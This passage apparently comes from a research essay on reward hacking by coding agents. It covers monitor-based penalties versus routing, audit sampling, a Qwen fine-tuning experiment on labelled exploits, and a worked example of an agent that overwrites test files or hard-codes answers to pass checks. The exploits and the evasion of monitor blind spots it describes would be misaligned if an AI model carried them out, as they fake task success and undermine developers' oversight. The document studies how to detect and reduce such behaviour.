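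The monitor's blind spots did less damage here because a policy that already earns full reward through the recognised trick has little to gain by finding another. Ward and colleagues call this pre-empting exploration. They also suggest that the disposable set may absorb part of what the policy learns from unflagged exploits, but describe their evidence for this as weak.

Another experiment comes closer to rare audits. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on long coding sessions, half of which contained exploits, and labelled a random fifth of the exploits. On 99 new tasks with a prompt that asked for cheating, the trained model never cheated, while the original model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without the prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, which was too little to distinguish the methods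 well. The experiment used one training run per method. A 1% audit rate would label only a twentieth as many exploits.

GRAFT can leave the model with less of the skill the developer wanted. Honest work updates both sets, so deleting one can remove useful abilities. If the policy starts exploiting on every attempt, it produces no honest work to learn from. Step 4 needs a hack-free task, which may be hard to find, and without that step performance fell almost to zero in two of six small test environments. Ward and colleagues suggest using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. This seems sensible, since a penalty suits a monitor with few blind spots and routing suits one that the policy could easily learn to evade.

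### The 40-ticket agent

Suppose the developer can run 1,000 audits on 100,000 tickets, of which 5,000 contain exploits. Auditing 1,000 random tickets would catch about 50 exploits. Auditing 700 would catch about 35, and the developer could then have the agent attempt each of those 35 tickets eight more times and audit the 280 new attempts, for a total of 980 audits. If the agent exploits in half of the new attempts, that adds 140 labelled exploits, each paired with an honest attempt at the same ticket.

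The auditors compare the test files with the originals before they run anything. An unauthorised change gets −1, even if the patch passes and fixes the fault. A sound patch gets 1, and an admission of failure or an honest mistake gets 0. These rewards keep the reflected penalty. If all eight attempts overwrite the tests, they all get −1 and the model learns nothing from the group. An engineer then writes a sound patch or an honest admission for that ticket, with a sentence explaining what was wrong with the other attempts, and the developer trains the model directly on that response.

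The overwritten tests on ticket 17 also justify a rule that compares the test files before and after every ticket and flags changes the ticket didn't request. This takes very little compute. If 3,000 of the 5,000 exploits overwrite tests, the rule catches nearly all of them, and a penalty of −1 is enough when detection is almost certain. The other 2,000 exploits, such as hard-coded answers, would probably become more common, as the second trick did in Countdown-Code, so the random audits have to continue. At first the audits would catch about 14 exploits instead of 35, but these would be exploits that the rule misses.

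A detector for hard-coded answers would have predictable blind spots, so I would use it for routing but not in the reward. I would also keep a second detector out of training entirely, to measure whether the exploit rate is really falling.

The eight-version test would show whether the agent has begun to avoid terse reports or Rust. If it avoids terse reports, the developer can take honest patches, write a terse and a long report with the same content for each, and train on the two as ties. If it avoids Rust, the developer needs honest Rust patches that earn a good reward, because two responses to the same ticket can't differ in the ticket's language.

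I would be most reluctant to use inoculation prompting on this agent. Its users constantly write instructions about passing tests, including instructions not to special-case them, and Dubiński and colleagues found that even a prompt that means the opposite of the inoculation prompt can bring the behaviour back. Before relying on the method, the developer would have to add such instructions to the evaluation and compare the exploit rates with and without them.
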